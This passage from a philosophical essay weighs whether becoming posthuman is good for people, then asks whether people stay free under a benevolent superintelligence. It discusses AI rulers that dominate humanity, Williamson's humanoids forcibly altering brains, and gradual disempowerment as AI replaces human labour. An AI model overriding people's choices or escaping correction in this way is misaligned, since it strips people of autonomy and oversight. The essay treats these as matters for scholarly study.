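Most cures for boredom change the person who is bored, for instance by giving her a growing mind or new tastes. Transhumanists think such changes would be worth making even if nobody were ever bored. Bostrom (2008) argues in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up* that some posthuman lives would be very good, and that it could be very good for most people now alive to become posthuman. The second claim needs its own argument. It may be splendid to be Joseph Haydn, but it doesn't follow that an ordinary man, whom Bostrom names Joe Bloggs, should want to turn into Haydn, because Bloggs might not survive the change.

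Bostrom sets aside the cost and danger of the technology and its effects on society. He acknowledges that some posthuman lives would be horrible, as some human lives are.

### More of what people already want

Bostrom starts with a story in which your bad knee heals, you think more clearly, and you get more out of Proust than out of gossip magazines, though the magazines still amuse you. You give up four hours of television a day and join a jazz band. These changes keep you within the human range, and Bostrom thinks they improve your life by any reasonable standard. By your 170th birthday, you listen to music that is as far above Mozart as Mozart is above bad Muzak, and you have invented new art forms.

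The argument behind the story is much the same for health, cognition and emotion, the three capacities he considers. People want more of each than they have. Those who have the most seem to want more too, and they are usually the best judges of what a little more would be worth. It would be a strange coincidence if further gains stopped being valuable at exactly the highest level any human has reached.

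The evidence that becoming more than human would be good for people is strongest for health. In a study of 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98, about 41 percent would not give up any remaining time in exchange for excellent health, and another 28 percent would give up at most one month in twelve. If frail people value another year that much, healthy people of the same age presumably value it more. Bostrom compares young people who think ninety years would be enough with able-bodied people who say they would rather die than be paraplegic, even though most people who have become paraplegic find their lives worth living.

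In one survey, only 27 percent of people said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When later asked whether reaching 100 would be worth a careful diet, regular exercise and no alcohol, 64 percent said yes. Bostrom suspects that people treat the first question as a chance to show that they have accepted death, and the second as a real choice. The second question may also have led them to picture a healthier old age. These answers don't directly show what people would want at 500, though anyone who no longer wanted to keep living by then could stop.

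For cognition, Bostrom relies on his impression that gifted people are at least as keen to improve as everyone else. A hundred dollars means far less to a millionaire than to a pauper, but a fine musician seems to want a better ear as much as a mediocre one does. Fame and money might explain the fine musician's desire, so Bostrom imagines people in solitary confinement for life with books and instruments, and guesses that the most musical would still practise at least as hard as the others. He admits that some people may have become good musicians because they wanted it more in the first place. Their desire to improve would then reflect their temperament and be poor evidence of what improvement is worth.

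Emotion is the hardest case because, even with illnesses such as depression set aside, people disagree about what would count as an improvement. Still, people try to feel less contempt, get over phobias and respond more warmly to those they love. Bostrom suspects that there are also valuable emotions that no human brain can produce. A young child can't understand why adults care so much about romantic love, and we may be in the child's position about these emotions. But he claims the support of the best judges only for health and cognition, so his case for emotion rests mostly on analogies like this one.

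He also tells a parable about a tribe that has always lived in a deep, narrow valley. A sage climbs the ridge, sees plains, forests and the sea, and tells the others that so much land must hold great riches. The range of possible posthuman lives is also far larger than the range of human ones, and it would be surprising if all the best lives were in the smaller range. This is a good reason to think that better lives are possible. It is a weaker reason to try to become posthuman, because the larger range must also include bad lives, and nobody yet knows what a posthuman life is like.

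Bostrom accepts that further evidence could defeat this case. It would fail for any capacity whose best level lies within the human range, as the best body temperature does. That seems unlikely for memory or musicality, and Bostrom has a separate argument, the reversal test, for people who suspect otherwise. It is more plausible for some emotions. A person can have too little fear, and someone who felt every stranger's grief as her own might be unable to help any of them.

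### What a more capable person might lose

Suppose Ruth, who phones her sister every evening and sings in a local choir, could become a thousand times more intelligent. The philosopher Nicholas Agar, who had earlier defended parents' freedom to enhance their children, thinks she should refuse. Agar (2010) argues in *Humanity's End* that the value of many experiences depends on the species of whoever has them. Choirs and phone calls are valuable to beings like Ruth, but a being with very different abilities might get nothing from them. He concludes that humans have a strong reason to stay human, even if posthumans would be perfectly happy with posthuman things.

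Bostrom doubts that people would lose their old pleasures, because someone who has learned to appreciate Schoenberg can still delight in folk songs. Jamie Bronstein (2010), reviewing Agar's book in the Journal of Evolution and Technology, sides with Agar. She points out that humans share ancestors with chimpanzees, but few humans take great joy in picking lice out of each other's hair.

Ruth would remember singing in the choir, whereas no living human remembers being a chimpanzee. A closer comparison is an adult who still likes ice cream and snow, as she did in childhood, but now plays hide-and-seek mainly for the children's sake. Similarly, Ruth would probably keep some of her pleasures, but her friendship with Tom might become more like looking after him. Aristotle noticed this problem when he wondered whether people really wish their friends the greatest goods, such as becoming gods, since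 they would then no longer be friends.

Part of Bostrom's answer is that some reasons apply only while a person is human. Ruth has a reason to sleep because her body needs it, but that gives her no reason to refuse a change that would end the need. If her interest in choral music is similar, she could lose both the interest and the singing without being worse off. Her love for her sister is different, because she wants her sister to be happy whether or not she herself remains the kind of creature that cares.

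Bostrom accepts that attachments like this can decide whether becoming posthuman is good for someone. If Mr Bloggs is devoted to Mrs Bloggs above everything, and she badly wants him to stay human, becoming posthuman might be bad for him on balance. Bostrom thinks such cases are exceptional, because a posthuman could keep most human commitments, and many of them more reliably than a human could. That is true of a promise to visit or to finish a book, but less true of a friendship between equals, which a promise cannot preserve once the two people are no longer equals.

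Ruth could avoid much of the loss if her sister and Tom changed with her at about the same pace. Bostrom assumes a society with many posthumans, so his posthuman wouldn't be alone among people she finds slow. But this answers Agar only if the people closest to Ruth also want to change. If her sister refused, Ruth might stay human because of it, or the two might lose their relationship.

Agar, in *Truly Human Enhancement*, later argued for moderate improvements that do not go much beyond what some humans can already do. Ruth could then have the memory of the best-read person alive and the health of the fittest, and still belong in the choir. Susan Levin suggests a further reason to stop there. *Human Nature and Aspiring the Divine* (Malanowski and Baima, 2022) reports her charge that transhumanists switch between the idea of a better version of ourselves and that of a being that merely comes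 after us. Reason and virtue are human qualities, so perfecting them should produce an excellent human, not another kind of being.

Moderate enhancement would bring much of the benefit with little of the danger to friendships. But the line between moderate and radical enhancement depends on the range of abilities humans happen to have, and Agar's concern applies even within that range, because a large gap between Ruth and the people she loves would threaten her friendships. If a whole town doubled its intelligence together, its people might lose less than one woman who rose to the top of the human range overnight and could no longer bear to talk to anyone she knew.

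### Courage and love without danger

Martha Nussbaum's essay *Transcending Humanity* (1990) discusses Odysseus, who turns down a goddess's offer of immortal, ageless life with her and sails home to his ageing wife. Nussbaum sees merit in his choice. She would accept people becoming much braver, kinder or more perceptive, but she objects to the wish to leave the basic conditions of human life behind, because human excellences are ways of coping well with those conditions.

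Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, sets out a later version of Nussbaum's argument. In this version, courage is a way of acting in the face of death, moderation is the control of appetite in a being that can become ill from excess, and justice divides up things that people need to live. Children depend on their parents for survival. If they did not, Nussbaum expects that human relationships would take on the "optional, playful character" of those among Homer's gods. In a passage quoted in First Things' *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, she also finds that loving someone despite love's instability has a beauty that a completely trustworthy love would lack.

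Fischer replies that immortality alone wouldn't remove all this. An immortal parent would still have to protect her children from injury and fear, and a failed marriage may be worse if the regret can last forever. Nussbaum seems to have come to accept some of this. In the Los Angeles Review of Books interview *Really Useful Vigilance*, she says that immortals like the Homeric gods could suffer terrible pain, betrayal, loneliness and loss.

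Transhumanists can add that posthumans would still be vulnerable. In *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, Coeckelbergh (2011) argues that even uploaded minds would need some kind of body, could catch some digital form of disease and would depend on one another. An article in The Philosopher grants that a life with no limits would have no stakes, but denies that advocates of enhancement want such a life. Anyone who claims that virtue needs danger also has to say how much danger it needs. The New Atlantis' *The Case for Enhancing People* quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel, who asks whether an average lifespan of 78 years just happens to provide the right conditions for the virtues.

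These replies work well against the claim that people must die in order to love or be brave. They work less well in Bostrom's plastic utopia, where people can edit their feelings. Ruth's love for her sister now exposes her to a grief she could do nothing to prevent. If she could end that grief in an afternoon, she would risk much less by loving, and she would be choosing each further day of mourning. She might choose to mourn for a long time, and people might come to admire that as they now admire courage. But it would be a different virtue, closer to loyalty, and I doubt that these replies fully answer Nussbaum's complaint.

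### Would it still be Ruth?

Aristotle also remarked that nobody would choose to have every good thing if they first had to become somebody else. Whether Ruth would become somebody else depends on what makes someone the same person over time.

On psychological theories of personal identity, a chain of overlapping memories, intentions and traits makes someone the same person over time. Ruth at 80 can be the same person she was at 30 without remembering being 30, as long as she remembers being 70, at 70 she remembered being 60, and so on. Walter Glannon has a stricter standard: he thinks the links must be direct and could not stretch across 200 years, so a longer life would not benefit the person who began it. Bostrom replies that people can have projects that take centuries and could improve their memories. He adds, much as Smuts did in reply to Williams, that Glannon's standard would imply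 that it is bad for a small child to grow up.

Bostrom thinks Ruth would most clearly survive if the changes came gradually, if she freely chose each one, and if they added new abilities without removing old ones or stopping her from using them. It would also help if she kept her memories and many of her basic desires and relationships, and could fit the change into the story of her life. He does not insist on every condition, because nobody insists on them all for emigration or religious conversion.

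According to biological theories, which Eric Olson and others defend, Ruth is a living animal and survives as long as that animal stays alive. She would survive gene therapy and implants, and even a treatment that replaced her whole personality, so survival in this sense may not give her much to look forward to. The two kinds of theory differ most about uploading.

| Procedure | Psychological theories | Biological theories |
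|---|---|---|
| Enhancing a living brain slowly | Ruth survives if enough carries over | Ruth survives |
| Replacing the brain with electronics, bit by bit | Ruth survives if enough carries over | Ruth may survive while her body lives, but not as software alone |
| Scanning that destroys the brain | Ruth survives, on many versions | Ruth dies |
| Scanning that leaves the brain intact | Disputed, because two people now continue her | Ruth stays where she was, and the upload is someone new |

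The last row is a problem for psychological theories. If the woman in the chair and the upload both remember Ruth's childhood, both seem to be Ruth. But if both were Ruth, they would be the same person, and they plainly are not, since one could be asleep while the other sings. Many psychological theorists therefore add that a person survives only if she has no rival. But then whether Ruth wakes up in the computer depends on whether her original brain was destroyed, which is odd.

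In *The Singularity* (2010), David Chalmers gave one argument that a person would not survive uploading and one that they would. The pessimistic argument starts with a scan that leaves Ruth unharmed, in which case the upload is somebody else. Destroying her brain during the scan would not change what happens in the computer, so the upload would still be somebody else, and Ruth would be dead. In the optimistic argument, doctors replace 1 percent of her brain each month with electronics that do the same job. If she is the same person after each month as before it, she is still the same person after a hundred months. Chalmers was reasonably confident that gradual uploading, as in Moravec's operation, would be a form of survival, and less sure about the destructive scan.

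Susan Schneider is more cautious in *Artificial You* (2019). She denies that a person is a program, because a person is one particular thing, while a program is abstract, like an equation, and can run on many computers at once. Ordinary objects also follow a continuous path through space, but only information about Ruth travels from her skull to the computer. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether electronics can support consciousness. To test this, she suggests replacing small parts of a brain with chips and asking the patient whether their experience has changed, though a chip that worked perfectly might make the patient report no change even if there was one.

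Gradual replacement involves no jump through space and leaves no second Ruth in the chair, but it still depends on consciousness surviving in the new material. Derek Parfit would have told Ruth to worry less, because he argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that what matters is whether someone in the future has her memories and character, not whether that person is strictly her. If Ruth is dying, she loses little by trying the scan. If she is 30 and healthy, she risks fifty years of life on a disputed theory. At technological maturity, when medicine could stop ageing, she would risk far more and have little reason to hurry.

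### Choosing with values that will change

Even if Ruth would survive, she still has to decide whether to go ahead. People usually decide by imagining each outcome, judging how good it would be and weighing it by its probability. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that this method fails in cases like Ruth's. Paul's example is an offer to become a vampire. Your friends have all accepted, and they say that it's marvellous but that no human can understand what it's like. You can't imagine the outcome, and you know it will change what you care about. Paul thinks many people are in a similar position when they decide whether to have a first child. She suggests that someone could still choose rationally for the sake of finding out what the new life is like.

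Ruth might instead rely on reports from people like her who have already changed. That helps with the first difficulty but not the second. Suppose she rates her present life at 60 out of 100. She would rate the posthuman life at 10 by her present values, since it has no choir and little of her sister in it, but at 95 by the values she would have after changing. Richard Pettigrew has proposed that people in this position give some weight to both sets of values. If *w* is the weight on her later values, the posthuman life scores 10(1 − *w*) + 95*w*, which is more than 60 only if *w* is above about 0.59. But Ruth can't work out what *w* should be from any fact about posthuman life.

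The reports may be very weak evidence, because a change can itself cause people to approve of it. A drug that makes people contented, for example, will also make them contented with having taken it. Suppose Ruth thinks a change is as likely to be good as bad. If 95 percent of people approve after a good change and 20 percent after a bad one, one person's approval should raise her confidence that the change is good to about 83 percent. But if the change makes 95 percent of people approve whether it is good or bad, their approval should leave her confidence at 50 percent.

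Ruth's approval after an enhancement is better evidence for some of Bostrom's three capacities than for others. A treatment that repairs her heart does not change her judgement, so her approval afterwards is good evidence. Better reasoning would change some of her values, but partly by showing her things she had missed. A direct change to her emotions alters the reactions she would use to judge it, so her approval is the weakest evidence in this case, which is also where Bostrom has the least other support.

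Asking what Ruth would want if she were fully informed does not help much, because she might have to acquire posthuman values before she could know posthuman emotions well enough to judge them. The same problem arose with the blissful being.

### A hundred welcome changes

Now suppose Ruth faces a hundred small choices instead of one large one. A clinic offers her a series of minor enhancements over fifty years, and she can stop whenever she likes. The first helps her sleep. The ninth gives her a superb memory. After the twentieth, she recovers from a patient's death in a day, which makes her a better nurse. By the fortieth, she thinks so fast that her sister's calls are a strain, so she accepts a change that lets her enjoy them with a small part of her attention. After the sixtieth, she no longer minds missing them. The eightieth removes her lingering guilt about this. At the end she is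 brilliant, serene and absorbed in a kind of mathematics she finds more beautiful than any music. She wouldn't make even a small effort to see her sister, and she thinks of the nurse who first came to the clinic as a rather sad, unfinished version of herself.

Each Ruth is glad of the change she has just had and freely chooses the next one, yet the first Ruth would be appalled by the last. This is possible because approving of each change doesn't imply approving of the end result, even though being the same person after each change does imply being the same person at the end. If each enhancement leaves 97 percent of her concerns as they were, and the changes fall at random, only about 5 percent of her original concerns remain after a hundred enhancements (0.97^100 ≈ 0.05). Chalmers's optimistic argument makes her situation worse, if anything, because if she survives every step, the woman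 who doesn't care about her sister is still Ruth.

In Ruth's case, the change is gradual and she chooses freely at each stage, as two of Bostrom's conditions require. But she loses her closest relationship and most of her basic desires, which violates other conditions. Meeting the first two isn't enough to protect her, because some of the enhancements remove her ability to mind a loss, even though gradual change gives her time to notice it.

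Bostrom would compare becoming posthuman to growing up. A seven-year-old may be horrified to learn that she will one day stop playing with toy horses, leave her mother's house and kiss people, but we don't think she should be able to veto growing up. Bostrom argues that if humans normally matured into posthumans, we would consider it a misfortune when someone didn't, as we do when a child fails to develop adult abilities.

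He is right that the first Ruth's horror does not answer the question. But Ruth has spent decades working out what she cares about, and her sister relies on her, whereas a seven-year-old has few settled values and hardly anyone depends on her. Growing up also usually preserves a child's most important attachments. The girl moves out but still loves her mother. If adults generally forgot their parents, she would have been much more worried about growing up, and rightly so.

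How the values change matters too. A girl who comes to like kissing has discovered something about it. She can remember why it once seemed disgusting and say what she had not understood. Some of Ruth's early changes are like this, since a clearer mind might show her that she had been unfair to a colleague. But in the eightieth change, she learned nothing that showed her guilt was unwarranted. The clinic removed the guilt, and would have removed it just as easily if she had been treating her sister disgracefully.

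A change of values is therefore more trustworthy if it came from learning something and would not have happened if the facts had been different. It is less trustworthy if a different treatment could have made the same person equally pleased with the opposite result. Another clinic might have led Ruth, through many steps she welcomed just as much, to care about nothing except her sister. Each final Ruth would pity the other, and neither one's satisfaction would be much evidence that hers was the better outcome. Growing up does not pass this test perfectly, because children in different families come to approve of different lives, but most of them end up agreeing about a good deal, including the appeal of kissing.

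Someone who takes these points seriously could still accept many enhancements. She would compare each stage with the first as well as with the one before it. She might freely change her health and memory but leave alone the feelings that help her notice when something has gone wrong. She could also ask the clinic to restore her old emotions for a month after every tenth stage, with her new memories intact, to see whether she was still glad of the changes.

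If the restored Ruth looked at her new life and wanted to go on with it, that would be much better evidence than the enhanced Ruth's contentment. But she might spend the month on the phone to her sister and then refuse to go back to the clinic, even though the enhanced Ruth would have said the day before that such a month was a waste of time. They would disagree despite knowing the same facts. A hedonist could decide between them by measuring how each life feels, and an objective-list theorist by asking what each contains. A preference theorist would first have to decide which Ruth's preferences count, and could not use the technology to settle that.

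## Would people be free under a benevolent superintelligence?

In some hopeful accounts, a superintelligence runs human affairs well. Suppose Marta lives under such a ruler and wants to sail alone across the Atlantic in a small boat, knowing that she might drown. Whether she is free to go depends on both what the ruler does and what freedom is.

### Three ideas of freedom

On the simplest view, Marta is free to sail if nobody stops her. Philosophers call this negative liberty, or freedom as non-interference.

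Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of the republican tradition in political philosophy, thinks this leaves something out, because a person can have a master who never gives an order. He holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if nothing forces the interfering party to respect other people's interests as those people judge them. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, recounts Pettit's example of a rider who lets a horse wander where it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. In Pettit's view, laws need not make citizens unfree if the citizens can effectively contest them.

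Autonomy means governing one's life by one's own reasons and choices, so it depends on what happens in a person's mind as well as on what others do. An addict may lack autonomy even if nobody controls or obstructs him, because his craving determines how he lives. A prisoner can still think for herself after losing nearly all her freedom of movement.

### The dictator, the protector and the zookeeper

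Marta's freedom to make her voyage would differ across three of Tegmark's scenarios. The benevolent dictator's strict rules might forbid it. The protector god would let her go, and might secretly turn aside a storm that would have killed her. The zookeeper might give her a lake to sail on. It is not benevolent, though it may take good care of the humans it keeps. According to Foro CILAC's *The 12 scenarios in which we could live*, it keeps a few of them for the machines' entertainment, much as people keep pandas.

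| Ruler | Does it interfere with Marta? | Does it have arbitrary power over her? | Does she live by her own reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolent dictator | Yes, when its rules require it | Yes | Largely, within the rules |
| Protector god | Hardly ever | Yes | Largely, but with false beliefs about what she has achieved |
| Zookeeper | Yes, by deciding where she lives | Yes | Only in small matters |

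Foro CILAC describes people under the protector god as still in charge of their own destiny. That is nearly true if freedom means non-interference, but false on Pettit's account, because they are in charge only as long as the god prefers it. The god's secrecy makes this worse. Marta could protest against a dictator, and one that cared about her might listen, but she cannot object to a ruler she has never heard of. The protector god therefore interferes with people least of the three, but arguably dominates them more than the dictator does.

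Marta's autonomy also suffers if the god helps her often. She would hardly be worse off if she wrongly believed she had sailed through one storm alone. But if the god secretly corrected all her serious mistakes, she would plan her next voyage around skills she did not have.

### A master who means well

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1970 that if people were lucky, the machines might keep them as pets. The Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak has said that people would like this. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) uses Pettit's theory to argue that they should not, because even a kind owner has power over a pet.

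Sparrow argues that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A ruler must explain its decisions, and people who reject the explanation must be able to stop it, in the last resort by overthrowing it. Nobody could overthrow a superintelligence, so even a friendly one that asked people what they wanted and then did it, like a civil service, would not be enough to make them free. Never *wanting* to harm anyone would not be enough either, because it still could if it did want to. Its makers would have to make it incapable of wanting to. Sparrow doubts that they could, and he fears that a machine with fixed motives might also have a fixed and mistaken idea of what is good for people. He also questions whether such a machine would be an agent. Luck answers this last doubt well by pointing out that a decent person cannot form the desire to torture a child for fun but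 is still an agent.

Pettit says that free citizens can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. Sparrow expects people to pander to a superintelligence as dogs do to their owners, and to find planning hard because they would always be wondering how it might react. These harms would shrink if people had good grounds to trust it, and nobody would have reason to flatter it if flattery couldn't influence it. People would still have the inferior standing of a pet, which many would mind, though they would all share it equally.

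The machine could also free people from human masters. Sparrow mentions that many women and employees have lived at someone else's whim. A ruler that guaranteed everyone an income and protection from violence could end most of that. Pettit wondered, in a passage that Luck quotes, whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain his ideal republic. Someone with a cruel husband or employer might be less dominated overall under one benevolent machine than under several human masters.

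Luck objects that the argument against a friendly superintelligence works equally well against God, who would have even more power over people. Anyone who accepts it should hope that God does not exist. That will trouble believers, but Sparrow could agree. Luck also imagines that humanity becomes so decadent that it decides to attack any alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. Only a superintelligence able to act against human interests could prevent this. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much as they can have under a ruler that interferes only when it is right to do so. He compares this with the philosopher Anca Gheaus's view that parents may dominate their children, because removing the parents' power would also remove much of the care and intimacy that children need.

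The example of the aliens gives us a good reason to want something that can stop people from harming others, but it does not justify stopping Marta, who endangers only herself. Parents stop children from endangering themselves, but their power fades as the children grow up. Unless people enhanced themselves a great deal, they would never catch up with a superintelligence as children catch up with their parents.

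### Folded hands

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947), robots called humanoids arrive in a small town and offer their services free. Their Prime Directive is to serve and obey people and to guard them from harm. They take over the banks and the police, drive Underhill, who sells robots, out of business, and forbid anything that might cause an injury. When people resist, the humanoids operate on their brains to make them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, built them after a war destroyed his planet, and designed them so that people could not misuse them. He tries to destroy them and fails. They operate on him too, and he wakes up contented, with no memory of what he was fighting. The story ends with Underhill folding his hands because he has nothing left to do.

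The humanoids would certainly take Marta's boat, because they consider only injuries. A wiser machine would also consider how much the voyage means to her, but it might still calculate that she would be slightly better off on land. Most readers would still want it to let her go. The story supports the principle that when a risk falls mainly on the person who takes it, her decision should count in its own right, and not only as evidence of what is good for her. The principle has limits, since many people who would defend Marta's voyage accept seat belt laws, which take away very little that drivers care about.

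Sledge's contentment after his operation is no defence of the humanoids, because they could have made him content with any treatment. The enhanced Ruth's satisfaction was little evidence in favour of her changes for the same reason.

### The right to be unhappy

Aldous Huxley gave the opposing side a much better advocate in *Brave New World* (1932). Technicians grow the citizens in bottles and condition them to enjoy the work of their caste, and a drug called soma relieves any remaining sadness. John, called the Savage, grew up outside this society reading Shakespeare. He argues with Mustapha Mond, one of its ten Controllers, who has also read Shakespeare.

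Mond admits that his society has sacrificed great art, free science and religion, but thinks stability was worth it. He describes an experiment in which the Controllers settled Cyprus with 22,000 people from the highest caste. Nobody wanted the dull jobs, civil war broke out, and 19,000 of the settlers died. John is unmoved and asks for God, poetry, danger and goodness. Mond tells him that he is claiming "the right to be unhappy", along with the right to old age, cancer, hunger and typhoid, and John says he claims them all.

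Much of Mond's case would fail at technological maturity. He needs people who are content with dull work because somebody has to do it, but machines could do it instead. Medicine could abolish typhoid without a ban on *Othello*. John could have poetry without accepting disease, so readers can take his side while giving up less than he does.

Technology would not solve the problem of conditioning. A citizen who swallows soma is doing what she wants, but the state has made sure that she could hardly want anything else. The debate supports the principle that free people need a chance to form desires their rulers did not choose for them. Parents also shape what children want long before the children can object, as Mond could point out, but few parents try to make their children incapable of questioning them, and there are millions of parents with different ideas. A single superintelligence that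 brought up every child would have to create that variety on purpose.

### Could anything make up for lost autonomy?

In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) claims that no reward can compensate for the loss of autonomy. He assumes a machine that acts in people's best interests and chooses better than they do, so they let it choose their films, then their partners and jobs. Eventually, they can either decide for themselves and do worse, or obey and live as something like slaves.

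He compares this to placing all of humanity under a conservatorship, in which a court gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone it considers unable to manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one for thirteen years. Her father controlled her money, work and daily schedule while she kept touring, and in 2021 she told a judge she wanted her life back.

Krook's main argument concerns the "happy slave". Slave owners in the American South claimed that their slaves were content, as if this justified slavery. Krook quotes Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery and wrote that slaves sing most when they are most unhappy. Douglass's reply showed that the slave owners had their facts wrong, but it doesn't settle what we should think about people who really were happy. Krook adds that captives can never be truly happy. If so, the slaves never had the happiness that was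 supposed to make up for their lost freedom, and their case cannot show that such happiness would have been too little. Slavery also involved whipping, forced labour for other people's profit and the sale of children away from their parents, so we can learn little from our horror at it about the value of autonomy alone.

Taken literally, the claim that nothing could compensate for lost autonomy is too strong. It implies that a patient is making a mistake when she gives up all control for three hours under anaesthetic to have her heart repaired. A man who gambles during manic episodes may ask his wife to keep his bank cards, and the claim implies that he is making a mistake too. Krook could restrict the claim to a total and permanent loss of autonomy, which is more plausible but applies to fewer futures. Someone who follows a machine's advice about her career has not lost her autonomy, any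 more than someone who follows her doctor's advice. Even the restricted claim is very strong. An objective-list theorist can say that autonomy is good in itself, but to accept the claim she would need to rank it above all other goods combined. Many people would rather live another sixty years under a kind guardian than die at thirty.

One of Krook's examples suggests a more moderate view. He cites an insurance study in which Waymo's self-driving cars had 88 percent fewer claims for property damage than human drivers and 92 percent fewer for injuries. He then imagines a car that will not let its owner drive to her best friend's birthday party on a rainy night. If it offered to do the driving, it would only change how she got there. If it kept her at home, it would be deciding whether the party was worth the risk, which is a judgement about what matters in her life. People could hand over a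 great many decisions about means and keep most of their autonomy, provided they went on making judgements of that kind themselves. (Marta would need an exception, because sailing the boat is the whole point of her voyage.)

The paper is more convincing on the loss of skills. Krook cites a survey by Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues of 319 people who used generative AI at work, in which those who trusted the AI more reported less critical thinking. The participants reported their own effort, so the survey doesn't show that their abilities had declined. But if judgement does weaken with disuse, people who had given up their decisions might be unable to take them back, or even to tell whether giving them up had been a good choice. That is a reason to turn down some attractive offers, even if autonomy is sometimes worth trading for other things.

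### When nobody needs the people

Krook's ruler wants what is best for people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have depended on people, and that this is an important reason they serve people as well as they do.

A café sells coffee to people who can pay for it, and most of them can pay because somebody needs their work. In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to labour, and about 70 percent is consumer spending. If machines did the work, most income would no longer go to workers, and businesses would produce less of what ordinary people wanted.

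States need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given them reasons to educate children and extend political rights. Even a tyrant needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. Some "rentier states" live on oil revenue and depend much less on taxes, so they can ignore their citizens. AI could put every government in that position and automate the police as well.

Culture has also depended on people. Ideas have needed people to spread them, so a belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If machines invented ideas and passed them on to other machines, a belief could keep spreading even after it had ruined human communities.

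This could happen even if every AI system does exactly what its owner asks, because each company replaces its managers when its competitors have done so. People also cannot easily use one institution to correct another. If voters who have lost their jobs get the state to share out the profits from AI, the state gains power over them, because they now rely on its payments and it no longer relies on their taxes.

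In the milder of two outcomes that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay prosperous but have less and less influence. They compare this to many Indigenous peoples in North America, who remain marginal within the states around them even though their art and traditions are in some ways flourishing. In the more extreme outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich.

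If this is right, citizens have been able to keep their rulers in check because no government could run the country without them. In a future like Altman's or Amodei's, where many AI systems work for many companies and states, citizens could lose that check even if no dictator ever took power. This loss is less of a threat under a single superintelligence that cares about people for their own sake, since it never needed them. But people would then have only its good will to protect them, which is the situation Sparrow objects to.

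Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks such accounts leave out resistance. In his view, they include feedback that speeds up the loss of power but none that slows it down, and he finds it implausible that whole societies would slide towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He follows the historian Alex Roland in saying that technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. He has good historical reason to expect conflict, but strikes and mutinies work because someone needs the workers and soldiers, so people would have to resist while they were still needed.

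There is also some evidence that institutions can outlast the need that helped create them. Many states support people with severe disabilities who will never work or fight. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. These examples are encouraging, but they are limited because these states still need most of their citizens.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest remedies, including taxes on AI revenue, rules that require human oversight, and AI delegates to argue for people's interests. They expect limits on AI to work mostly as stopgaps, because the more wealth a limit costs, the stronger the incentive to get around it.

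### What people would want if they knew more

A superintelligence might place limits on itself. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed that it carry out humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence* explains this as what people would collectively choose if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had done more of their growing up together. Programmers would build a machine that studied people and worked out what they would want, instead of listing human values themselves.

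Yudkowsky illustrated the idea with a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. If a man asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is there, a helpful machine should realise that he would want box B. Similarly, it should let Marta sail if she would still want to after fully understanding the weather and her own abilities, even though she would be safer at home. People would probably want, on reflection, to be free to make many of their own mistakes, so this machine would be much less likely than the humanoids to smother them.

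The machine would still dominate people. If Marta protested, it could tell her that a wiser Marta would agree with it, and she couldn't check this or make the machine give way. Pettit thinks that people who put their own interpretation of someone's interests above hers are dominating her, and a more accurate interpretation would not change that. The man can check the prediction about the diamond by opening box B. If the machine predicts that Marta would come to *value* different things, she may have no way to check, and the machine would have to decide which Marta's preferences counted, as the clinic did with Ruth. If people, on reflection, wanted the machine to give up all its power, the domination would end, but nobody knows whether they would want that.

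### Refusing and leaving

People could also have a right to refuse the machine's help or to leave its territory. This would have saved Sledge from surgery. In *Brave New World*, Mond sends people who do not fit in to islands, where he says they will meet the most interesting men and women in the world. But when John asks to go too, Mond refuses because he wants to continue the experiment, which shows that a right to leave still gives the ruler all the power if it depends on his permission.

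People who wanted to leave would also need somewhere to go. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people may become unable to take part in some areas of culture without AI, much as they now need lawyers to deal with the courts. Those who left would need land, energy and medicine, as well as skills that might have been lost generations earlier. A benevolent superintelligence could provide all of this, and some writers have designed utopias around communities that people are free to join and leave. Those who left could then live without interference and largely by their own reasons, but they would still have a master in Pettit's sense, because the superintelligence could always bring them back.

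### Compared with the present

People already lack control over the forces that shape their lives. Marta's chance of affording a boat depends on wages, interest rates and house prices that nobody set with her in mind. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) argues that an economy geared to growth is already out of line with human well-being, and notes that billions of people cannot meet their essential needs. A benevolent superintelligence might only replace these forces with one that takes people's well-being into account.

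Republicans would see an important difference between depending on nature and depending on someone's decisions. A drought may ruin a farmer who relies on rain, but she has nobody to please. If an official controls a dam and gives her water every year, her harvests improve, but she now has a reason to stay on good terms with the official. Markets are like the weather in this way, although landlords and employers are more like the official. A superintelligence that managed the economy would decide many things that nobody decides now.

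The farmer might still want the dam. If she could be sure of the water, she would lose only her status as someone who doesn't depend on anyone's good will. Her children went hungry in the last drought, so she may think that a small loss. Marta has never gone hungry and wants to be alone on the ocean with nobody looking after her, so she could reasonably think the same loss much larger.

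## Who would share in such a future, and who would pay for it?

The farmer and Marta would both get something from a benevolent superintelligence, even if they disagree about its value. Other people might get nothing. Machines might replace humans entirely, or a small group might keep the benefits. A great many people might also die in the attempt to create such a future.

### Machines as heirs

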